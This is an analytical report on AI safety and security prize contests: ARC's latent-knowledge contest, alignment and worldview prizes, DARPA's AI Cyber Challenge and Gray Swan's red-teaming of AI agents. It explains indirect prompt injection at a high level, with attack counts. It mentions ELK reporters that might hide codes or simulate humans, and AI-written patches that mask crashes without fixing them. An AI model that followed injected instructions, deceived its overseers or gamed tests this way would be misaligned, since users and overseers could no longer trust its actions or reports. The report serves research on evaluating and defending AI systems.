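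| Reward answers that help a second AI system reconstruct the predictor's state | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in its wording or in made-up details | Honourable mention if a simple code defeats it, prize if only a subtle one does |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the internal state changes a little | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once a disguise becomes good enough | A small internal change can mean a large change in the world, as when someone adds "not" to a sentence | Prize |
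| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Honesty may be easiest at first, and easier to keep than to abandon | A stronger predictor may start to represent the world in an entirely different way | Prize |

An entry could therefore win a prize and still be wrong. ARC awarded 32 prizes, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea that was new to its researchers or could be refuted only with a new idea, but the largest prize was $20,000. The organisers said that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples they hadn't seen before, but most explored approaches they had already considered. They had not expected so many people to converge on the same methods.

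The ELK contest was an expensive way to buy solutions, because ARC paid many people for ideas it already had. But ARC also wanted newcomers to understand the problem well enough to contribute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people for ARC to hire. For hiring, it is useful to know that an applicant independently rediscovered ARC's own ideas. Karnofsky entered too, and ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that his proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on its board. He spent 20 to 30 hours in all, and said afterwards that he understood the problem much better but had no solution that excited him.

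The judges had trouble being consistent, even with a public list of counterexamples. Some entries failed for reasons that had the same structure as a listed counterexample but were not technically the same, and ARC was unsure whether these deserved a prize. It acknowledged that its standards had shifted between the two halves of the contest and that it had surely made mistakes, which it had no time to correct.

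After the results came out, one entrant with an honourable mention argued that ARC's objection did not apply to his method. An ARC researcher replied that he might have misunderstood the proposal, then discovered that he had been reading a different submission by the same person. The researcher still doubted that the method worked, but agreed that it looked more promising than some others. This took a long exchange about one proposal out of 197, and most contests of this size could not give every losing entrant that much attention.

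### Choosing the judges

The AI Alignment Awards, which ran two contests in 2022, drew criticism for their judging panel. One contest was on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In a well-known example, an agent learned to play a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right. The other contest was on corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down.

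The judges were Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. A critic who thought highly of them noted that, by a quick count, they had only one first-author paper between them at a leading machine learning conference. He worried that outsiders would see a wealthy community that could not persuade a single senior researcher to take it seriously. He guessed that more than 60 per cent of the people in his laboratory would react in a similar way.

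The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who understood the two problems. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares of a founding paper on corrigibility. The contests were also not mainly for established researchers. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, other things being equal, but said that nobody had yet defined either problem well enough to grade entries precisely.

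A well-known professor who has never thought about corrigibility may reward a polished paper that misses the problem, while specialists may reward whatever fits their own way of thinking. Outsiders cannot tell whether a panel has made either mistake. One of the people helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize had the same worry about it, but thought that its partly measurable criteria, larger panel and outside reviewers reduced the risk. A sponsor without measurable criteria can still use a mixed panel and publish the judges' reasons so that readers can assess the decisions.

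### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders have offered prizes for arguments against their own views on AI. One was the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its published probabilities about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The size of a prize depended on how much the fund changed its estimates. The contest ended when FTX went bankrupt that November.

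The Future Fund's rule was unusually precise for a contest of ideas, but it measured only the sponsor's opinion. A bad argument that persuaded the fund would have won more than a good one that did not. Entrants also had to guess how open-minded the fund was, and its staff could have paid a large prize only after admitting a large error.

Open Philanthropy launched a similar contest in March 2023 but did not tie payment to a set change in its estimates. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of between $25,000 and $50,000, totaling $225,000. One winner argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another that AI systems are very unlikely to become deceptive by default.

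The winning entries do not seem to have changed Open Philanthropy's views much. When asked about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schukraft said that staff opinions varied and that he would not interpret the entries as having moved even the judges "a ton". The winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges because the contest had asked for the best challenges to the judges' views.

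He also cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. He said a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and he asked researchers not to treat the winning topics as the most promising to pursue.

This was a sensible way to judge a contest for criticism, since judges who reward only what they already believe will learn nothing. But it means that readers cannot conclude that a winning argument is correct, or even that the sponsor thinks so, and a losing entrant cannot conclude that her argument was worse. The prizes paid for clearly written objections, which may help other people in the debate even if the funder does not change its grants.

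A contest that changes nobody's mind could still be informative if it shows that good objections are hard to find. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that a strong objection to its view exists, and that a contest would have a 40 per cent chance of finding it and convincing the judges. If no entry convinces them, the chance that such an objection exists falls to about 38 per cent. But if the judges are so attached to their view that the contest had only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the figure falls only to about 47 per cent. A funder that wants to learn from a contest with no successful entries therefore needs some judges who do not share its views.

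Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 recognition prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for work done outside the contest. The institute had run a 2022 tournament in which forecasters and experts debated the risk of human extinction and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the organisation's AI worldview. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but by the time of the award it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

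### The case for a very large prize

If small prizes attract little new work, a much larger one might attract more. Before FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities examined whether to help launch a widely advertised prize for solving open problems in alignment. The prize would have ranged from tens of millions of dollars to $1 billion, an upper figure that came from discussions among funders at the time. The author spent about 16 hours on the study and described it as very preliminary.

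The case starts from the premise that a famous prize can attract a great deal of research. The author estimated that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety up to 2022. The author compared this with the work on the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems, and estimated that work at a million hours for one problem and so seven million for all seven, over about twenty years. If an alignment prize drew one-fortieth as much work, it would add 175,000 hours to the AI safety total, or about 5 per cent. The author gave a 5 per cent chance that it would draw a quarter as much, which would add 1.75 million hours, or more than half of the work done up to 2022.

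| Outcome | Hours added | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fortieth as much work as the Millennium Prizes | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| A quarter as much | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 |

The last column assumes that the smaller prize would attract as much work. The author thought this plausible in the first case and less plausible in the second.

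The comparison is the weakest part of the estimate. The author later accepted that the mathematical prizes owe much of their appeal to the prestige of the problems. The prizes also did not cause most of the work on those problems. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down the million dollars. The calculation counts all the hours people spent on the problems, but it should count only the hours the prizes added.

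In hindsight, the author would have preferred to use existing alignment prizes for comparison. The latent knowledge contest allows a rough comparison. ARC's first 30 proposals came from 25 people, so 197 proposals suggest about 164 entrants. If each spent 20 to 30 hours, as Karnofsky did, ARC paid about $55 to $85 per hour of work. That is close to the most optimistic figure in the table, though the contest involved a tiny fraction of the money. But Karnofsky may have worked longer than most entrants, and the figure excludes ARC's own time. It also doesn't show that a contest a thousand times larger would attract a thousand times as much work.

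The case also assumes that the added hours would be about as valuable as those of existing researchers. The author reasoned that a small share of researchers produce most of the important ideas, and that a famous prize could attract brilliant people from other fields. A colleague, Marie Buhl, doubted this because established computer scientists already earn well and would lose a lot by changing direction. The people most attracted by the money might therefore not be the best researchers. If most entrants already worked on alignment, the prize would mainly move them from one problem to another.

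Outsiders also need a question they can answer. The author wanted one that nearly all alignment researchers consider important, that appeals to its intended participants, and that has survived criticism from someone sceptical of the whole idea. Alignment researchers did not agree on such a question, and the study cites an estimate that at most five people were systematically comparing research agendas to find one.

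Entrants must trust the judges. Few outsiders would spend months on a problem if winning depended on whether five alignment researchers liked the answer. The author therefore favoured engineering problems with a clear result and advised against an enormous prize for philosophy or theory. This is good advice, but it removes much of the reason for the proposal, because many of the questions that alignment researchers find hardest have no clear test.

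An unclaimed or badly defined prize might make alignment research look frivolous, and newcomers attracted by the money might make AI more capable without making it safer. Very high salaries might buy more full-time work than a prize would. Several contests of $10 million each might reach more kinds of researcher than one of $100 million. The author was "mildly excited" about the idea only if it was done especially well, but became somewhat less so after hearing others' comments.

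### Grand prizes and annual awards

In his 2026 essay on prizes, Delaney revisits the idea of a very large award, perhaps billions of dollars, for solving alignment. A diverse panel of safety researchers would pay it only if its members agreed with great confidence that someone had succeeded. Delaney doubts that a single prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

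The panel would also have to balance the risk of rejecting a sound solution against the risk of accepting a flawed one. Suppose each of seven judges has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a sound solution and a 10 per cent chance of accepting a flawed one, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows what happens if the panel receives one sound solution and 200 flawed ones, about as many entries as ARC received.

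| Votes needed | Chance of accepting the sound solution | Chance of accepting at least one flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 42% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 3.5% |
| 6 of 7 | 58% | 0.1% |
| 7 of 7 | 21% | 0.002% |

A false winner would be much worse here than in an ordinary contest, because developers might rely on the winning solution. That favours a strict rule, but under the strictest one, someone who really had solved the problem would probably not be paid, and entrants would know this from the start. Requiring five votes out of seven looks like a good compromise only if the judges' mistakes are assumed to be unrelated, and judges from one small field are likely to overlook the same flaws. A more diverse panel would reduce this danger, but its members might not agree on what it means to solve alignment.

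An annual award for the best safety work avoids this difficulty, because a panel can choose the best paper of the year without deciding that it solves anything. Delaney suggests such prizes, perhaps at leading conferences and only for people outside the big AI companies, because the money would matter more to those people. He warns that judging the prizes might not be the best use of experts' time. A reader of his essay proposed a "Nobel prize for AI safety", with a trusted panel choosing the year's best technical, policy and field-building work. The reader thought the main reward would be prestige, though money could help establish a new award.

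An annual award would also go mostly to people who would have done the work anyway, as critics of the AI Alignment Prize complained. One participant in that contest suggested two separate prizes. A conventional award would raise the standing of the field, while a second prize would run all year, pay for any work above a certain standard, and subtract whatever salary or grants the author had already received for it. Under that rule, a researcher with a $50,000 grant for work the judges valued at $20,000 would get nothing, but a student who did the same work unpaid would get the full $20,000.

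## Competitions to attack and defend systems

Security contests need less judgment than contests for alignment ideas, because organisers can usually test whether an attack works. Someone who claims to have found a flaw in a program can submit an input that makes it crash, and the organisers can run the program on that input. They can check a repair by installing it, trying the same input again and running the program's ordinary tests.

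It is harder to show that a defence works, because its designers can test it only against the attacks they thought of, and they may have missed one. People will trust the defence only after skilled outsiders have tried hard to break it, and a contest gives those outsiders a reason to try.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge had used simplified programs, but this contest used real open-source software, which hospitals, utilities and banks depend on.

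The organisers planted flaws in copies of real projects. In the final, a system earned most of its points by submitting inputs that triggered a flaw and patches that repaired it. It could also earn points by judging whether another tool's warning was correct and by linking findings that concerned the same flaw. A patch was worth up to six points and a triggering input up to two, because a patch saves developers more work. Late submissions earned less, and teams lost points for inaccuracy.

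Forty-two teams entered. At the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) reported, their systems found 22 of the 59 flaws planted in five projects and patched 15. They also found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Seven teams reached the final, and the organisers held three unscored practice rounds with them to find faults in the rules and the equipment.

The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. The seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally reported 70 planted flaws, and some accounts still use that figure.

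The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of them in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study by competitors and organisers, counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that independent engineers reproduced 27 issues, some of which were not security problems. One affected project, for example, warns users to expect errors when it opens a document, so an input that causes an error there reveals nothing new. Even when a crash shows that a program has a flaw, a person may still have to decide whether it matters.

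Patches need human review too. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and to a simple patching tool from the winning system. Experts found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other tool's 57 were wrong, although all had passed the automatic tests. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The organisers had also reviewed the finalists' patches by hand, and found that even the two highest-placed teams got 16 to 21 per cent of theirs wrong.

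Newer models still have this problem. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet from the security company 1Password, tested two 2026 models on six serious real-world flaws. Both models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the final with 393 points, nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. Two strong systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Standard automated testing could have found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and they estimate that a system that reliably combined such techniques would have finished in the top three. The contest was therefore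 a good test of whether a system could work unattended for six days, but it did not reliably show which team had the best ideas.

### What $152 per task means

DARPA said the systems spent about $152 per task, and compared this with bug bounties, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* defines a task as any successful triggering input, patch, assessment of a warning or group of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models.

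At $152 each, that sum would pay for about 2,360 successes. But the counts in Zhang and colleagues' study total only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after duplicates are removed, or about $600 per submission. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, since one team sent in more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw.

The cost per distinct flaw found is a more useful measure. Theori, a security company that came third, spent about $940 per flaw, and Team Atlanta about $2,400, including the cost of any patches. That is still cheap for serious flaws, but these figures leave out two years of development and the prize money. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that has survived years of testing.

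### A grant inside a prize

The contest paid $29.5 million in three stages. Seven small businesses received $1 million each in March 2024, before they had shown a working system. The seven semifinal winners then received $2 million each, and the top three finalists shared $8.5 million.

| Team | For a proposal | For the semifinal | For the final | Total | Points in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
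| Team Atlanta | – | $2m | $4m | $6m | 393 |
| Trail of Bits | $1m | $2m | $3m | $6m | 219 |
| Theori | – | $2m | $1.5m | $3.5m | 211 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | – | $2m | – | $2m | 154 |
| Shellphish | $1m | $2m | – | $3m | 136 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1m | $2m | – | $3m | 105 |
| Lacrosse | $1m | $2m | – | $3m | 10 |
| Three small businesses that missed the final | $3m | – | – | $3m | – |
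| All teams | $7m | $14m | $8.5m | $29.5m | |

The $1 million awards were formally prizes, but they worked like grants. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) explains that they replaced a track DARPA had planned to fund through a federal research programme for small businesses. Government experts scored written proposals for feasibility, technical approach and plans to share the code, and DARPA (2024) said the money was for developing the systems.

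Teams earned the $2 million awards with their semifinal results and could spend the money during the year they had to prepare for the final. Less than a third of the competition's prize money depended on the final. Lacrosse, whose system broke down early in the final, still received $1 million more than the team in fourth place.

Each finalist also received about $525,000 in cloud computing and AI credits for development, practice rounds and the final, based on the sum of the amounts listed in *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's report on its system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). AI companies donated some of the credits.

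Four of the seven small businesses that DARPA funded in advance reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 teams. The experts may have picked strong teams, or the money may have made them strong, and the results don't show which. Two of the top three teams, including the winner, Team Atlanta, had no advance award. Team Atlanta may never have applied for one, since it is a partnership of universities and Samsung, not a small business, but the open contest still allowed DARPA to find it.

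Entrants took most of their risk before the semifinal. About 32 teams received no cash and had to pay for most of their work themselves. After the semifinal, DARPA paid seven teams to improve systems it had already tested, much as a grant-maker renews its most successful grants.

### Whether anyone used the tools

Finalists had to agree to open-source their systems before accepting their prizes, and all seven did so. But more than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each team had built its system for the contest's cloud service, which the organisers later switched off. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines.

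Several of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, and their paper presents software to solve the problem, so they had a reason to emphasise it. Four teams had in fact released a version that could run on a single machine, or instructions for making one. Still, a sponsor that wants people to use the winning tools should test them outside the contest before paying the last prize.

DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. Woeste reports that the Fuzzing Brain team's system has found 62 flaws, of which the software's maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. These results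 are better evidence of the tools' value than the results on planted flaws, because the maintainers had no stake in the contest.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to use the tools. A researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the firm had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some thought their own staff were enough, while others were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success, working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

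Some of this progress would probably have happened without DARPA. AI companies were improving their general-purpose models at the same time, and by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws by itself. The finalists, who have an interest in promoting their tools, reply that these are much cheaper to run. Anyone is also free to inspect and adapt them, which is usually not true of AI companies' products.

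### Paying people to attack AI agents

AI systems can also be the targets of a contest. In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and leading AI companies.

One of these contests, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Entrants tried to make agents based on 22 models do specific harmful things. The organisers rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to succeed, so that people with different skills had a chance to win a prize.

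A later contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people took part and held 271,588 conversations with agents based on 13 models. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 worked. The organisers gave each model a different random name for each participant, to keep people from choosing targets by reputation.

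About 13 per cent of the submitted attacks succeeded, but real attacks could succeed more or less often. Entrants could try an attack several times before submitting it, and real attackers may be more or less skilled than the entrants. In most of the models, the organisers also switched off extended reasoning, which people may leave on in ordinary use. The contest does show that hundreds of outsiders could find thousands of working attacks on current products in a few weeks.

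AI companies also offer bounties for such attacks. Reflection, an AI developer, is co-sponsoring a three-week bounty run by Gray Swan, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The bounty targets agents as companies deploy them. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far and says it should lead to better models and safeguards.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a sponsor has made such improvements. Anyone can see whether a flaw in Linux has been fixed, because the code is public, but a company can retrain a model without saying what it changed. A funder could require the sponsor to repeat the successful attacks on its next model and publish how many still work. This would show whether the sponsor had acted on the competition's results, though it would not prove the new model safe.

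### When nobody finds a flaw

A successful attack shows that a system has a flaw, but a contest in which every attack fails is much weaker evidence that the system has none, even if many people took part.

Suppose each attack on an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and that attempts are independent. The agent has a 74 per cent chance of withstanding every attack in a contest with 3,000 attempts, but an attacker who then tries 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Entrants may also use the same few methods, which would make the contest even less informative.

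Organisers can measure what entrants miss by planting flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, all seven systems together missed nine of the 63 planted flaws, and the best single system found only 43, missing about a third. The systems may have found a smaller share of the real flaws, which had already escaped the projects' ordinary testing, so many may remain undiscovered.

After a competition, a sponsor can report how many people attacked the system, for how long, with what access and for what reward, but it shouldn't say that the system is secure. The next attacker may have more time or a better AI model, and may stand to gain far more than the prize.

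### Keeping attacks out of the wrong hands

Contest results can help criminals as well as defenders. After the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers privately reported the real flaws to the software's maintainers. They withheld the details until a fix was ready or 90 days had passed, a common rule in the security industry.

DARPA had planned to release the contest's data in October 2025, after it finished reporting the flaws. Waiting protected users but delayed research, and other researchers still lacked much of the data when Zhang and colleagues published their study in 2026. A sponsor could reduce the delay by publishing the data on planted flaws first, since these exist only in the contest's copies of the software.

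There is no equally good safeguard for the tools. A tool that finds flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues argue that publishing such tools still helps defenders, because the tools repair flaws as well as find them. This argument is convincing when users install patches quickly, but many infrastructure operators cannot, so attackers may learn of a flaw long before the operators can fix it.

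Temporary secrecy may be harder to arrange for attacks on AI models than for software flaws. A patch can remove a flaw from a program, but an attack on one model may also work on others, whose developers may need months to retrain them. Organisers can withhold the attacks and publish only counts and broad categories, but other researchers then cannot check the counts.

### Secrecy and publication

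A company may ask entrants to keep everything they find confidential, especially if the product is unreleased. If the agreement has no end date, the company can fix a flaw quietly or ignore it, and entrants cannot warn anyone. A charity that funded the contest would then have paid for the company's product testing.

The AI Cyber Challenge's rules allowed people to publish the systems' code, design and performance. Gray Swan's 2025 contest included some unreleased models, and the organisers hid the names of all the models from entrants. Hiding the names lets a sponsor keep a product secret during a contest and still name it in the published results.

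A company that must give away its code may lose the advantage it hoped to gain from winning, so some companies may decide not to enter. Theori has nevertheless turned its system into a commercial product.

### Screening people and their reports

Organisers may want to know who entrants are before giving them access to powerful tools or sensitive targets. DARPA asked teams in the open track for a five-page technical plan. OpenAI and Anthropic have schemes that give vetted users more freedom to do security work with their models, and Mierczuk and colleagues used both schemes in their study of patches.

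Screening can exclude the unknown outsiders a contest is supposed to find, particularly people without an employer or a published record. Entrants can also avoid screening easily if they can use models that anyone can download and run. The security company Tenzai won a three-month contest in 2026 with such models from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Metz, *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*).

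A more common problem is worthless reports. Chin and colleagues report that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. Open bounties attract such reports because sending one takes almost no effort.

The AI Cyber Challenge penalised inaccurate entries instead of limiting who could submit them. A team with 50 per cent accuracy on a project lost 6 per cent of its points for that project, and one with 40 per cent accuracy lost 13 per cent. Without these penalties, Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more. The penalties kept the contest open but discouraged teams from submitting uncertain findings, some of which might have been correct. A bounty could charge a small deposit and return it for any serious report, though this would deter people with little money.

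### Containing the entrants' agents

Sponsors must also prevent entrants' AI agents from attacking systems outside the contest. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems ran for days without human control and were designed to find ways to break software. The organisers blocked their internet access, except to approved AI services and the resources needed to build the software. This also stopped teams from getting outside help.

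The closed environment made the contest safer and fairer, but outsiders could not repeat the contest once the organisers switched the environment off. The organisers could avoid this by releasing a smaller version of the environment that runs on ordinary computers.

Gray Swan used a different safeguard in its 2025 contest by giving the agents simulated tools, so a successful attack could not send real money or delete real files. But a simulation may leave out protections that a real product has, or weaknesses that appear only when the product is connected to other software. Testing deployed agents, as Reflection's bounty does, gives more realistic results but carries a greater risk of accidents.

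Tenzai's contest went further still by having entrants look for flaws in live networks belonging to banks, airlines and government agencies. Organisers cannot isolate networks that are in use, so they have to specify which systems entrants may test, limit what agents may do there, and be able to stop them quickly. Each of these limits leaves part of the network untested, and a real attacker would not follow any of them.

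## Running a challenge as a separate job from funding research

A grant-maker does most of its work before the money goes out, when it decides whom to fund. Someone who runs a prize challenge has to write rules for strangers, build a test, judge the results and defend those decisions. Knowing a research field helps with some of this, but not with running a secure network or checking whether a winner is under sanctions.

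To keep the two jobs separate, a funder can pay for a challenge and have another organisation run it, or it can fund only research and leave challenges to others.

### From choosing the problem to paying the winners

To choose a problem well, organisers must know the research field and the conditions under which anyone would use a solution. Ideas to Impact, a British aid programme that ran prizes from 2014 to 2019, misjudged those conditions in Ghana. It offered a prize for ways to dispose of old gas cylinders because it expected the government to reform the gas trade, which would have left the country with millions of them. According to Itad's *Cylinder Prize evaluation report*, gas businesses opposed the reform after the organisers had awarded the prize, and the reform did not go ahead. A prize for hardware to verify an AI treaty would carry a similar risk, because the treaty might never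 be agreed.

Writing the rules takes legal and technical skill. Vague rules lead to disputes, but very detailed ones can put people off. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) quotes a warning from the National Academy of Engineering that careless organisers may discourage unorthodox approaches or "scare away potential contestants with excessive bureaucracy". A simple precaution is to try the rules on a few made-up entries before the launch, including a useless one that meets every requirement.

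The organisers then have to find entrants. *Celebrating Record Years in Prize Competitions and Citizen Science* (Kempe, 2024) summarises a US government report on 251 federal competitions in fiscal years 2021 and 2022. The median competition received 33 submissions, so a sponsor hoping for unexpected ideas from outsiders cannot assume that the right people will hear about the contest. *Rising to the Challenge* (Brown, Gould and Stott, 2020), a review of six Ideas to Impact prizes, advises sponsors to budget for reaching the people they want and, where those people have little money, for helping them take part.

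If a contest needs a test, someone must build and run it. Crawford and Wulkan report that for the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA built a network with no internet connection, along with an operating system to go with it. The final needed 300 kilowatts of electricity, and 180 tons of cold water to keep the machines from overheating. Few grant-makers employ people who could set this up, and a fault on the day could keep the best team from winning.

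Judging can also involve several different skills. In the Ideas to Impact prizes, online judges scored the entrants' written reports and an independent "verification agent" checked the data in them. A live panel then chose the winners, using the finalists' presentations and the agent's findings (Stott and Gould, 2020, *Evaluating the Value for Money of Ideas to Impact's Innovation Inducement Prizes*). This arrangement is sensible because an expert who can tell whether an idea is good may have no way of knowing whether the entrant's results are real. In an AI safety contest, an engineer could rerun each finalist's code before the experts discussed what the results meant.

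Losing entrants may challenge the result. The Center for AI Safety's competition terms make all the judges' decisions final, which saves time but makes mistakes harder to correct. In the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, an ARC researcher discovered that he had confused two proposals only because the entrant argued with him. A contest could allow appeals only on questions of fact, such as whether the judges had read the right file, and have someone outside the panel decide them.

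Organisers must confirm that the winners are eligible before paying them. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned entrants in one of its contests that potential winners might have to fill in a second form before receiving any money.

Brown and colleagues found that much of a prize's value can be lost after it is paid unless someone connects the winners with people who will use or develop their ideas. One US contest that prepared for this paid $129,000 for ways to release location data without exposing anyone's movements, and received more than 70 algorithms. Government experts then coached three teams to make their code more reliable and better documented, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Appendices for the Implementation of Federal Prize and Citizen Science Authority* (2024). Similar help might have made the AI Cyber Challenge's systems easier for outsiders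 to use.

### What administration costs

Sponsors usually publish the prize money but not the cost of running the contest. Crawford and Wulkan put the prize money for the Cyber Grand Challenge at about $9 million, excluding the venue and computing equipment. That figure must have included the $5.25 million paid to finalists in advance, so not all of it rewarded results.

The few published estimates that allow a comparison suggest administration can cost far more than the prizes. The 1878 estimate for the Royal Agricultural Society's trials and Jim English's estimate for a modern $50,000 prize both put the purse at about a tenth of the total cost or less. Both are rough figures for contests with small purses and a lot of publicity or testing, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of running a $10 million prize.

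The U.S. Code requires a report to Congress every two years that describes the staff and money used to run each competition under the main federal prize law. However, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's entry for the location data contest, for example, gives the prize money but not the cost of running the contest.

The share of a challenge's cost that goes to judging depends heavily on the size of the purse and the number of entries. Suppose it costs $80,000 to write the rules, advertise the contest, build a test and pay the winners, however many people enter. If two judges each spend an hour on every entry, at $150 an hour, judging adds $300 per entry.

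| Purse | Entries | Cost of administration | Administration as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | $110,000 | 52% |
| $100,000 | 400 | $200,000 | 67% |
| $1 million | 100 | $110,000 | 10% |
| $1 million | 400 | $200,000 | 17% |

A small contest therefore looks more wasteful than a large one, even when the organisers do the same work. A sponsor that wants to keep administration below a fixed percentage would do best to offer a bigger prize, which the problem may not need. The table also shows why large numbers of AI-written entries especially threaten small contests.

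A better test is whether the whole contest, including its running costs, achieves more than a grant programme would for the same money. Stott and Gould compared Ideas to Impact prizes with grant projects that had similar aims and found broadly similar value. One prize, for helping communities in Nepal adapt to climate change, cost more than its comparison project but also had larger effects. The prizes tended to involve more organisations and give them more freedom, while the Nepal comparison project was better at delivering its promised results.

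This evidence is useful but limited. The projects in each comparison differed in more than how they were funded. Stott and Gould also concluded that the prizes had met expectations, but the organisers had revised those expectations along the way, and revised expectations are easier to meet.

### Who pays and who runs the contest

The UK's Department for International Development funded Ideas to Impact, a group led by IMC Worldwide ran its prizes, and the consultancy Itad evaluated them. SafeBench's sponsor and administrator were also separate from each other. In both cases the sponsor supported prizes without having to become an expert in running them.

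The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, has done both jobs. On one page, it announced a grant programme for AI safety and the Norm Hardy Prize, an annual award of $10,000 for making computer security easier to use. The grants covered brain-related technologies, computer security for AI systems, and simulations of many AI systems interacting. Foresight had received outside funding for the grants, and the technology organisations Agoric and Protocol Labs sponsored the prize.

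When the same staff run a prize and a grant programme, they can use what they learn from one in the other. A prize entrant with a promising design, for example, might be a good applicant for a security grant. But staff have a conflict of interest if a grantee enters the prize, because her winning would make the earlier grant look well chosen. Cybench's grant and prize came from different organisations, so the prize was some evidence that people other than the grantmaker valued the work.

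A funder that pays only for research has no part in running a challenge. It may still affect challenges, since its grantees can enter them, but it does not help choose the problem and does not learn what the losing entrants tried.

### How independent the judges are

A separate administrator does not guarantee independent judges. For example, Scale AI paid for the prizes in the Center for AI Safety's contest for test questions and also helped judge the entries.

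The terms barred the sponsor's staff and the organisers from winning, but not a judge's relatives, former colleagues or research partners. They also did not stop the sponsor's judges from favouring entries that suited the company. A company that sells tests or training data might prefer questions it could use in its own products. The Center's organisers could object, but they might want the same questions, since the contest's questions were collected for a paper.

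The judges may still have chosen well, and a sponsor that is in effect buying questions can reasonably pick the ones it wants. But winning such a contest is weaker evidence of quality than winning one whose judges gain nothing from the result.

Organisers can limit the sponsor's influence by ranking entries on their median score instead of their average. Suppose three outside judges each give entry A 7 out of 10 and entry B 8, while two judges from the sponsor each give A 10 and B 8. Entry A wins on the average, by 8.2 to 8, but B wins on the median, by 8 to 7. The median does not offer this protection if the sponsor has three of the five seats.

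Federal contests have stricter rules. The U.S. Code bars judges who have an interest in an entrant, or employment or family ties to one. Agencies must also write guidelines to keep their panels balanced and open. HHS, the U.S. health department, states in its judging guidelines that criminal conflict-of-interest laws also apply to outside experts who count as special government employees.

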